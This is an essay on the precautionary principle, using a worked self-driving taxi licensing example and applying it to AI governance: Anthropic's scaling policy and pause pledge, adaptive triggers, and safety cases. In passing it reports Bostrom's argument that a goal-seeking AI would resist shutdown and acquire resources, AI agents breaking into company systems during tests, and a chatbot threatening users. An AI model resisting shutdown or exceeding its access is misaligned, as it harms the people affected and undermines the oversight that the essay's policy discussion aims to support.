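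Gardiner's conditions make the principle much easier to defend than plain maximin, but also much narrower. Sunstein lists three situations in which eliminating the worst case causes serious problems: when doing so is costly or risky, when it means giving up large benefits or possible "miracles", and when it creates new risks of unknown size. Gardiner's conditions exclude most of these situations. But they will also exclude many of the decisions that regulators find hardest, because people often expect a new technology to bring large benefits.

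*There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner on different grounds. It argues that his principle fits people's intuitions about precaution less well than a handful of practices from navigation do, and that no single scale ranks such practices from weak to strong. This seems right about how careful people behave, since they use margins, backups and lookouts long before they think about worst cases. But the argument doesn't show that Gardiner is wrong about the cases that meet his conditions.

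### A ceiling on losses

A council that finds maximin too extreme could instead set a ceiling, ruling out any option with a plausible loss of more than 100 lives. This excludes the full licence, which could lead to 200 deaths. The pilot, which could lead to 30, and refusal, which could lead to none, both remain, and the ceiling does not rank them.

The council then needs a second rule for choosing among the remaining options. If it uses averages, the pilot wins as long as the chance of the fault is below 54%, so both the engineers and the consultant would vote for it. On the engineers' figures, the ceiling leads to 12 more deaths on average, the difference between 52 and 40. Councillors can argue about whether ruling out a loss of 200 justifies this. The company can also redesign its proposal. Adding the second stopping system reduces the full fleet's largest loss from 200 to 35, which brings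 it back under the ceiling.

But a ceiling has to apply to the combined loss from all the cars that could fail together. Otherwise, the company could split its fleet into three and apply for three licences, each with a possible loss of about 67 lives. Every application would pass, but all the cars would have the same fault, so the city could still lose 200 lives.

### Precautionary duties over advanced AI

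Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a legal duty to take precautions against the most extreme AI risks. They argue that precaution has grown from a rule of environmental law into a general principle of international law that covers any threat to humanity's existence. Human rights law separately obliges states to take positive steps to protect life. In their view, the two together oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on the probability. They think laws such as the EU's AI Act leave this risk unaddressed because they deal with narrower harms.

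This is an argument about how the law should be interpreted, and no court has to accept it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The dispute over whether it binds states that have not signed up to it dates back to at least the 1990s. The duty Druzin and colleagues describe is also closer to the Rio Declaration than to maximin. It would require states to act on the risk, perhaps through inspections or licensing, but would not by itself require a ban.

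In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By July 2026, the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

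The two conditions closely match the two things a standard risk assessment needs and often lacks. Scientific consensus would settle the dispute about how likely the harm is, and public support would settle, at least for practical purposes, whether the benefits are worth the risk. The Statement also shifts the burden of proof to developers. Unlike a temporary pause, the ban has no end date and continues until they have persuaded both scientists and the public.

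Its preamble also addresses Gardiner's second condition by distinguishing superintelligence from AI tools, which, in its words, may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". If tools can deliver most of the benefits, people give up fairly little by doing without superintelligence, and precaution is easy to justify. Someone who thinks that only superintelligence will cure most diseases would reject that premise and see the ban as sacrificing many lives. Signatories and opponents may therefore disagree more about the benefits of superintelligence than about its danger.

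Neither condition is easy to apply. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or how small the remaining risk must be before development counts as safe. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. That suggests the condition on public support was far from met, but a campaign's poll is weak evidence of what people would choose after hearing the case for the benefits. The negotiations on autonomous weapons suggest how hard it is to get governments to agree on a ban.

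### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that its strong form gives no guidance. As he defines it, the strong form requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulating and doing nothing both carry such risks, so the principle forbids every option.

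In the taxi case, the full licence might lead to 200 deaths. The pilot might lead to 30 if the cars have the fault, and if they are good, it would save 40 fewer lives than the full licence. Refusal might leave 100 people to die in crashes that good taxis would have prevented. If the council may not choose any option that could lead to deaths, it has no permissible choice.

Sunstein thinks people don't notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature too much, worry too little about familiar dangers, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. Countries also focus on some risks and neglect others. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease, so it makes little sense to call either the precautionary one.

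This explanation partly begs the question. A councillor who counts a death the city causes as worse than one it fails to prevent may hold a moral position she would defend on reflection. She could then say that refusal harms nobody, in which case the principle would no longer forbid refusal. The objection works fully only against people who count both kinds of death as harm.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster cites Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, as a defender of the precautionary principle's coherence against critics such as Sunstein. Steel's central requirement is consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Any usable version has to state how much harm, and how much evidence of it, triggers action. The council can check different triggers by counting each option's largest regret as its loss: 200 for the full licence, 40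 for the pilot and 100 for refusal.

| Council forbids a plausible loss of more than | Options left |
|---|---|
| 30 lives | None |
| 50 lives | Pilot |
| 100 lives | Pilot, refusal |
| 200 lives | Full licence, pilot, refusal |

The paralysis Sunstein describes appears only in the first row of the table. With a trigger of 50 lives, the principle gives a definite answer, and it rejects both refusal and the full licence for the same reason. Steel's reply therefore refutes the claim that precaution can never guide anyone. But the council still has to choose the trigger, and a councillor who already knows which option she wants can pick a number from the table that produces it.

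Gardiner avoids paralysis differently, by limiting his principle to cases where the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum and there is little of value to gain beyond it. If refusing a technology could also be disastrous, the principle does not apply. This is better than having a principle that contradicts itself, but the council still has to find another way to decide.

### How likely is "plausible"?

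Every workable version of the precautionary principle excludes far-fetched dangers. Without that limit, anyone could block the taxis by imagining a catastrophe, or block a decision to refuse them by imagining that refusal would lead to a worse one. Hopster writes that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree that the harm must be a realistic possibility. Even the strong version that Sunstein attacks, as he defines it, requires the harm to meet a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility.

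Critics reply that calling a danger "realistic" is already a judgment about its probability. A council that ignores a one-in-a-billion fault but acts on a one-in-ten fault has set a threshold somewhere between them. To decide which side of that threshold a danger falls on, it needs the probabilities it was supposed to be able to do without.

Gardiner's answer is to consider only credible threats, which is reasonable but doesn't explain how to recognise one. Steel more specifically looks for a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause the harm, and such a mechanism can be identified without knowing its probability. The hidden fault has one, because the cars share software that relies on the mobile network, and the network can fail. An engineer can examine each step. For advanced AI, Druzin and colleagues rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a system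 pursuing almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal. This is also a mechanism, though people who accept that it could operate may still disagree about whether it will.

The critics are right that this approach still requires some judgement of likelihood, but that judgement can be much rougher than calculating an average requires. Suppose the council treats any danger with a probability above 1% as plausible. The engineers, the consultant and the inspector put the probability of the fault at 10%, 30% and 60%, so all three consider it plausible. They can therefore agree on whether the ceiling applies, even though they couldn't agree on which licence has the best average.

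A probability threshold can guide action despite disagreement only if all the estimates fall on the same side of it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes a case where they don't. Some philosophers want to protect AI systems from suffering if there is a significant chance that the systems can feel anything. But experts disagree so deeply about how to test for consciousness that nobody can say with confidence whether a given system meets that threshold. Forecasts of human extinction from AI pose a similar difficulty if one group puts the chance near zero and another above 10%.

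Any sharp cutoff also produces odd results. With a threshold of 1% and a ceiling of 100 lives, the council would forbid an option with a 1.1% chance of losing 101 people, an expected loss of about one life. It would allow an option with a 0.9% chance of losing 10,000, an expected loss of 90. A sensible council would lower the threshold as the possible harm grows, but once it does that systematically, it is multiplying probability by severity again.

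### Waiting for evidence

A version of the argument appears in AI policy under the name "evidence-based policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want regulators to hold back. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to learn first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues took the more moderate position that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard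 of evidence.

There is a good case for requiring an explanation of how a harm would come about before adopting a strict rule against it. Without one, nobody can tell whether the rule would prevent the harm. A strict rule aimed at the wrong danger also costs money, blocks useful products and may be hard to repeal.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and unprecedented ones have no record at all. Engineers took comfort from the nine successful missions the space shuttle *Challenger* flew before the launch that destroyed it. By the reasoning behind the 3/N rule, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above about 28%.

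They also note that tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation, and that five of Bommasani's sixteen co-authors had industry ties not disclosed in their article. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not weaken the argument for a high standard of evidence.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. The researchers accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registering advanced models with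 the government, paying for outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

Bommasani and his colleagues also want a registry, incident reports and monitoring, although they don't say how regulators should bring these about. The remaining disagreement over process rules is mostly about their cost and whether they will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues say the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if the information later persuades a legislature to pass stricter rules, it will have served its purpose.

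Process rules do not stop a harm that occurs before there is evidence of the risk. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves. Closing borders works best at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease, and may achieve little once the disease has spread. They expect the same of AI failures that cascade through connected systems. The comparison supports early action only against harms that spread quickly and are hard to reverse, and a regulator would still have to judge which harms those are.

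"Waiting" also means opposite things in the two debates. In AI policy, companies usually keep building while the government waits for evidence, but in the taxi example, the cars stay off the road while the council waits. The council could require the company to cut off the network on a test track and publish the results, a process rule that both sides of the AI dispute could support. Whether the taxis may carry passengers in the meantime depends on who has the burden of proof.

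## Deploying in stages and keeping decisions reversible

Test tracks can show only part of what self-driving taxis will do on city streets, so a council that waits for full proof before licensing them may wait forever. If it licenses the whole fleet at once, it may discover a fault only after residents have sold their cars and the bus company has cut its routes. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time they know, control "has become costly and slow".

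### Choosing so that mistakes are cheap

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer options that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and correct a mistake quickly, and that the mistake leaves them only slightly worse off than the right choice would have. He also wanted a low "control cost", the cost of applying the remedy. If nobody knows the control cost in advance, he would choose the option with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off if it fails.

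Suppose the council can get a large fleet in two ways. One company offers cheap fares for an exclusive ten-year contract, with its own depots and special lanes. Or three companies with different software would rent ordinary garages and renew their licences every year. The second option probably costs more per trip, but the council can stop one company operating without losing the whole service, and a single fault is less likely to stop every car. Collingridge accepted this trade-off. His case studies included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle, where long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure brought economies of scale but made mistakes very expensive to correct.

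Most of this seems not to apply to software, since a company can update a thousand taxis overnight. It can also withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, though not one it has published for anyone to download. Knowing what to correct is harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the kinds of risk that societies have found harder to manage. That description fits a general-purpose AI agent much better than a taxi.

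Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions about it. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to identify these people or how to give them influence over more powerful groups.

### An experiment on the public

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He treats releasing such a technology as an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one, so he starts from the ethics of medical research.

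Doctors normally need informed consent from each subject in an experiment. This requirement doesn't transfer well to the taxis, because everyone who uses the streets is a subject and any one of them could veto the pilot, however large its benefits. Nobody could fully inform them either, since some risks are unknown. Van de Poel instead derives sixteen conditions from four broader principles of medical ethics.

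| Principle | Conditions | In the taxi pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other ways of learning first; monitor the risks and protect privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks where reasonable; scale up gradually; stay flexible; don't weaken society's resilience | Test-track trials first, a small fleet, and buses that keep running |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | A named official who can suspend the service |
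| Respect autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw | A council vote, public notices and a way to complain |
| Be just | Exclude, protect or particularly benefit vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | No pilot confined to a poor district that the taxis barely serve |

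Van de Poel deliberately asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit. Medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but a council can't calculate that balance without the figures. His framework can therefore be used where the standard method fails, though it leaves much room for disagreement about what counts as reasonable.

Some of the conditions are hard to meet. A passenger can withdraw from the pilot by taking the bus, but a pedestrian would have to stay off the streets. Revoking the council's licence wouldn't undo a death, and in the example even the small pilot means a net loss of 30 lives over ten years if the cars have the fault. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) also raises the issues of unequal treatment and regulatory arbitrage. A company might, for instance, run its riskiest trials in the city with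 the least oversight.

Gradual scaling is also meant to limit harm and improve learning, but these aims conflict when faults are rare, because a pilot small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal them. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a hundred cars would have to drive for more than a decade to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

### What a year of waiting is worth

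The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a planner can have a reason to delay an irreversible development even if she cares only about average results. If better information will arrive later, she loses the chance to use it by building now.

The taxi council can calculate this value. Suppose it accepts the consultant's probabilities of 0.5 for good cars, 0.2 for mixed and 0.3 for the fault. If it must choose once for ten years, the full licence averages −8 and the pilot 22. But it could run the pilot for one year, then close the service if the fault has appeared or license the full fleet for the other nine years if it hasn't.

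Assume that deaths prevented and caused are spread evenly over the ten years. If the cars are good, the plan saves a tenth of 60 plus nine-tenths of 100, or 96 lives. If they are mixed, it saves 9.5. If they have the fault, the pilot year costs 3 lives, and missing the fault costs another 180. Let $d$ be the chance that the pilot reveals an existing fault, and assume that it gives no false alarms. The average is then

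$$0.5(96) + 0.2(9.5) - 0.3\,[3 + 180(1-d)] = 49 - 54(1-d)$$

Keeping the pilot for all ten years yields 22, so expansion is better only if $d$ is above one half. A pilot that the council would also close if the fault appeared in the first year yields $22 + 8.1d$, so expansion is better than that only if $d$ is above about 0.59.

| Chance that the pilot reveals the fault | Expand after a clean year | Keep the pilot, but close it if the fault shows in year one |
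|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.1 | 23.2 |
| 50% | 22 | 26.1 |
| 80% | 38.2 | 28.5 |
| 100% | 49 | 30.1 |

The fault appears only when the mobile network fails, so 15% is a realistic figure for a pilot in which the vehicles just drive around. The engineers put the chance of a long outage within ten years at 0.8, which is about 15% a year if outages are equally likely every year. Deliberately cutting off the network, first on a test track and then in a closed part of the city, would make $d$ much higher.

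If the test nearly always finds the fault, all three advisers can also vote for the staged plan without changing their minds about the cars. The engineers, who put the chance of the fault at 10%, would license the full fleet today, but by their own figures the staged plan does better if $d$ is above about 7%, because few lives would be lost to a year's delay and it might prevent a disaster. The retired inspector, who puts the chance at 60%, would prefer the staged plan to refusal if $d$ is above about 82%.

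People also use the value of waiting to argue against regulation. Under the heading "Strategic Forbearance and the Option Value of Information", the International Center for Law & Economics argues that regulators should wait when they know little about a technology, because prescriptive rules often do more harm than good in that situation. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue instead that governments should make radical efforts to keep their options open if transformative AI is possible at all.

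Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever step is easier to undo. Rules may be harder to undo than they seem, since Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, complain that legislators often write a law and then leave it alone for five or ten years. Such a law is also a commitment made before the evidence is available. A rule with an expiry date, or one that mainly produces information, would be much easier to defend on these grounds.

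### Signposts, triggers and prepared actions

An adaptive policy sets out in advance how it will change. It includes measurements to monitor (signposts), values that call for a response (triggers), and actions prepared before they are needed. A council might write the following policy for the taxis.

| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when the network fails | Any taxi fails to stop safely | Suspend the whole fleet the same day |
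| Injury crashes per million miles | Above the human rate for three months | Halve the fleet and investigate |
| Bus journeys | Down by a fifth | Pay to keep the main routes open |

The bus row matters because it measures how dependent the city is becoming on the taxis, which crash data would miss.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that this should be the default way to regulate new technologies. It builds on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a technology, with its own benefits and side effects. Regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing, so they need to review and update their rules. The paper deals separately with extreme outcomes and with reactions to regulation. Regulators should identify the extreme outcomes that some technologies might produce and rehearse scenarios before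 they occur. Companies and users react to rules by evading them or organising a backlash, so regulators need ways to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

The EU's AI Act shows what can happen otherwise. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, with risk tiers based on each system's intended use. General-purpose models then came into wide use, and Reuel and Undheim point out that these didn't fit the tiers because they have no single use. Legislators could add a section on these models only because the Act was still under negotiation. If the models had arrived a few years later, the law might have done little about them.

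Adaptive rules also have drawbacks. Reuel and Undheim list insufficient oversight, insufficient depth, uncertainty for companies and capture by the industry. More frequent revisions give lobbyists more chances to influence the rules. Whoever writes the rules must also decide how firmly to bind future regulators. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes scheduled, nonbinding reviews, which leave room for judgement but let a busy or timid regulator do nothing.

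A fixed trigger avoids that problem but can give false alarms. If the taxi pilot wrongly failed one in ten sound fleets, the staged plan would lose about 4.7 lives on average. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to loosen it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

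Some AI companies have set triggers for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The commitments took an if-then form. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not put them in place in time, it pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

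The pledge always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor be about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge. The main reason given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

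In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also reported that the triggers had worked inside the company. They led it to build better filters for dangerous content, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But it was much harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

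This is a problem for adaptive policy in general, because a trigger is useful only if people can tell when it has been met. The problem may be even worse for agreements between companies. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know exactly where the threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

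Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition holds in a close race with uneven safeguards. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

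Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but publishing a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies release anyway probably won't. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing similar reports. They say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

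They still ended up more favourable than they began. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be so expensive. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That seems a fair judgement of the 2026 choice, but accepting it means accepting that the trigger was never as firm as many people had believed.

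Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, after a year in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January, paused the general release of new advanced models, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

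So a company can pause without having promised to, and Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to do so. But outsiders cannot rely on a voluntary delay, because they cannot predict it or demand it next time. Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block both the training and the release of models that are too risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate", and objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example.

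### When stopping becomes too expensive

Staged release depends on the council being willing to act on what it finds. Stopping may be hard by the end of the pilot, because the company may have bought the full fleet and drivers of ordinary taxis may have left for other jobs. If the pilot has an 80% chance of revealing the fault, but there is only a 60% chance that the council will then stop, the effective value of $d$ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the staged plan is no longer better than keeping the pilot.

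Dependence on AI can grow faster than dependence on taxis. Anthropic advertises a deal to integrate Claude into the core business of the accounting firm KPMG, which has more than 276,000 staff. If many firms reorganise their work around one company's agents, switching those agents off will itself do harm. Collingridge thought competition made this worse, because rivals concentrate on improving the technology they already have and stop looking for alternatives. A chief executive with shareholders has another reason to carry on, and Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" in his essay. Investors don't always punish caution, though. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after listing on the stock market, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news. One jump in a new and volatile share is weak evidence about how investors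 would treat a year-long pause.

Defenders of staged release reply that dependence is partly a choice. The council can keep the buses running, license several companies, and agree on compensation for closure before anyone has invested. It can also issue licences that expire after a year unless it votes to renew them. The service then ends if the council does nothing, so the company has to produce evidence to keep it running. These measures cost money, some of which will look wasted if the cars turn out to be good, but they are far easier to adopt in the first year than in the fifth.

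### Who may move the trigger

Whoever sets a trigger can usually change it, and the temptation to do so is greatest when the trigger is about to be met. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards and also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not require that protection. This may well be right, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the change was a correction or an excuse.

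Forbidding all changes would be no better, since an adaptive policy has to change as developers learn more. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger, because it had concluded that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had feared. It also began testing its models less often, because it had found that testing every three months led to rushed work. Both changes loosened the rules, but they were based on what Anthropic had learned about the risk or the tests. The removal of the pause pledge is a mixed case, because Anthropic cited both what it had learned about ambiguous thresholds and what its competitors might do.

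Publishing every change makes this easier to judge. Anthropic keeps a log of its revisions, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as paid outside hackers do. Anthropic declared that goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can compare this claim with the goal's original wording, but they have to trust the company's assessment that it succeeded.

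A stronger remedy is to take control of the trigger away from the company. The council can put it in the taxi licence and require a public vote to change it. For AI, Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file their plans for specified emergencies, including what would make them act and what they would do. A company could also post a bond and forfeit it if the trigger is met and it fails to act. He expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. The bond would have to exceed what the company stands to gain by carrying on. A city could probably set one that large for a taxi firm, but it would be much harder for a company like Anthropic, which the stock market valued at about $1.3 trillion when it announced its six-week delay.

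## Limiting the machine and requiring a safety argument

A trigger in the taxi licence takes effect only after someone notices a problem. The council can also restrict the taxis from the first day, so that any hidden fault would kill fewer people. Safety engineers tend to prefer this, because they can often make an accident less harmful without knowing how likely it is.

The second stopping system cut the full fleet's net loss under the fault from 200 lives to 35. Suppose the council also lowers the taxis' top speed and caps the number that may depend on one mobile network. Assume these limits together reduce the loss to 25 lives and, to keep the sums simple, do not change the outcomes in the other two states.

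| | System is good | System is mixed | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence with limits | +100 | +10 | −25 |
| Small pilot | +60 | +5 | −30 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full licence with limits is better than the pilot in every column, so the council can choose it over the pilot without estimating any probabilities. Refusal is still the best option if the chance of the fault is above about 66% (with the chance of a mixed system held at 20%). The retired inspector puts the chance of the fault at 60%, so even he would vote for the limited licence, which on his figures saves 7 lives on average.

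In practice, limits usually have drawbacks. Slower taxis attract fewer passengers, and some of the people who stay away will drive themselves. The limited licence still does better than the pilot in every state if it saves more than 60 lives when the cars are good and more than 5 when they are mixed.

The result also assumes that a death caused and a death prevented count equally. If, for example, the limited fleet would prevent 50 deaths and cause 75 when it had the fault, a councillor who counts each death caused as two deaths prevented would score it at −100 in that state, against −70 for the pilot. She would also prefer the pilot if the cars were mixed. The limited licence is no longer better in every column once a death caused counts for more than about 1.14 deaths prevented. Although engineering has settled much of the argument about the fault, it has left almost all of the argument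 about values unresolved.

### From a failed sensor to a standstill

Operating limits are the conditions, places, speeds or permissions within which a system may act. Car engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), explains how the company uses such limits when it approves new driving software. Managers can exclude dense fog, cap the miles the fleet may drive, give fewer of those miles to a city with less predictable weather, and release the software to a few cars first. The mileage cap helps against undiscovered faults because it limits how many people are exposed to them.

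Within those limits, engineers add layers of protection, so that if one fails another can still prevent an accident. A run-time monitor checks the system while it runs, and a fallback takes over when the monitor finds a problem.

A taxi might be travelling at 30 miles per hour towards a junction when its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, begins to fail. A monitoring program compares the lidar with the cameras and radar many times a second. When the lidar stops detecting a parked van that the cameras and radar still detect, the program marks the lidar as unreliable.

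The car now has to slow down until it can stop within the distance its remaining sensors cover. If they reliably cover 15 metres, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} \le 15$$

which gives 10 metres per second, or about 22 miles per hour. At 30 it would have needed nearly 25 metres.

Stopping at once would leave the taxi in the middle of the junction, so it crosses slowly and pulls in at an empty stretch of kerb. A second computer, with its own power supply and connection to the brakes, keeps an up-to-date stopping route to follow if the main computer also fails. Once the taxi has stopped, it turns on its hazard lights and alerts the company's staff, who keep it out of service until someone has inspected the lidar.

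The engineers who design this sequence can test whether it works when a lidar fails without knowing how often lidars fail. They can cover the sensor on purpose a thousand times, which is far quicker than driving until a thousand lidars fail by themselves. The 3/N rule still limits how much they can conclude from a thousand successful tests.

Choosing where to stop matters because a stationary car can be dangerous. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case based on a 2022 robotaxi crash. The robotaxi began to turn across oncoming traffic at night because its software predicted that an approaching driver would slow down and turn off. The driver did neither, and the robotaxi made an emergency stop in his lane. Several people were injured in the collision. Koopman and Widen want engineers to account for what can happen after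 a stop, including a second vehicle hitting the car or an ambulance getting stuck behind it.

### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have used safety cases for decades. The taxi company might write one about network failures.

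| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the licensed streets, a taxi stops safely if the mobile network fails |
| Argument | It has two ways of stopping without the network, and either is enough |
| Evidence | 1,000 tests of each, with the network cut off |
| Rebuttal | Both use the same battery, so one electrical fault could disable them together |
| Answer | A separate battery, and 1,000 more tests with the main one disconnected |

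A full safety case contains hundreds of such claims, each supporting a broader one. Safety engineers call rebuttals defeaters, and a good author looks for them. If the company can't answer a defeater, it has to fix the car or make a weaker claim, perhaps by leaving tunnels out of the licence. The claim covers only the licensed streets, so driving on snowy mountain roads would need a new argument.

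This doesn't remove probability from the decision, since someone still has to judge whether 1,000 tests are enough. But the judgement is now about one stopping system and not about everything that could go wrong in ten years, and the inspector can point to the exact line he disagrees with. The author also has to say what "acceptably safe" means. (British law, for example, compares driverless cars with careful and competent human drivers.)

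### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's safety case is organised around the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues published.

| Area | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Design | Hazards in the system; cybersecurity; whether the car meets its written requirements |
| Driving | Avoiding collisions that others start; predicted crash rates; bad stops and strandings; obeying the rules of the road; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injuries |
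| Known problems | The worst plausible result of each software bug; risks that remain unresolved; problems that appear on the road |

Some of Waymo's methods are close to a standard risk assessment. The company predicts how often the new software will crash, using real collisions, near misses and simulations, and compares the result with human drivers. Other methods are ways of managing risk without good probabilities. For cybersecurity, Waymo looks at how difficult an attack would be and how much damage it could do, and considers how likely an attack is only when it has the information. For severe injuries, it tracks how quickly its staff are discovering new kinds of dangerous situation. If they find several every week, many more are probably still undiscovered.

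Favarò and colleagues say the risks can't currently be added up into one figure, so the company with the longest driverless record does not decide on releases by calculating expected harm. Instead, specialists report on each of the twelve criteria to a committee of senior managers, and a safety board makes the final decision after considering them all. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has blocked a release in the past.

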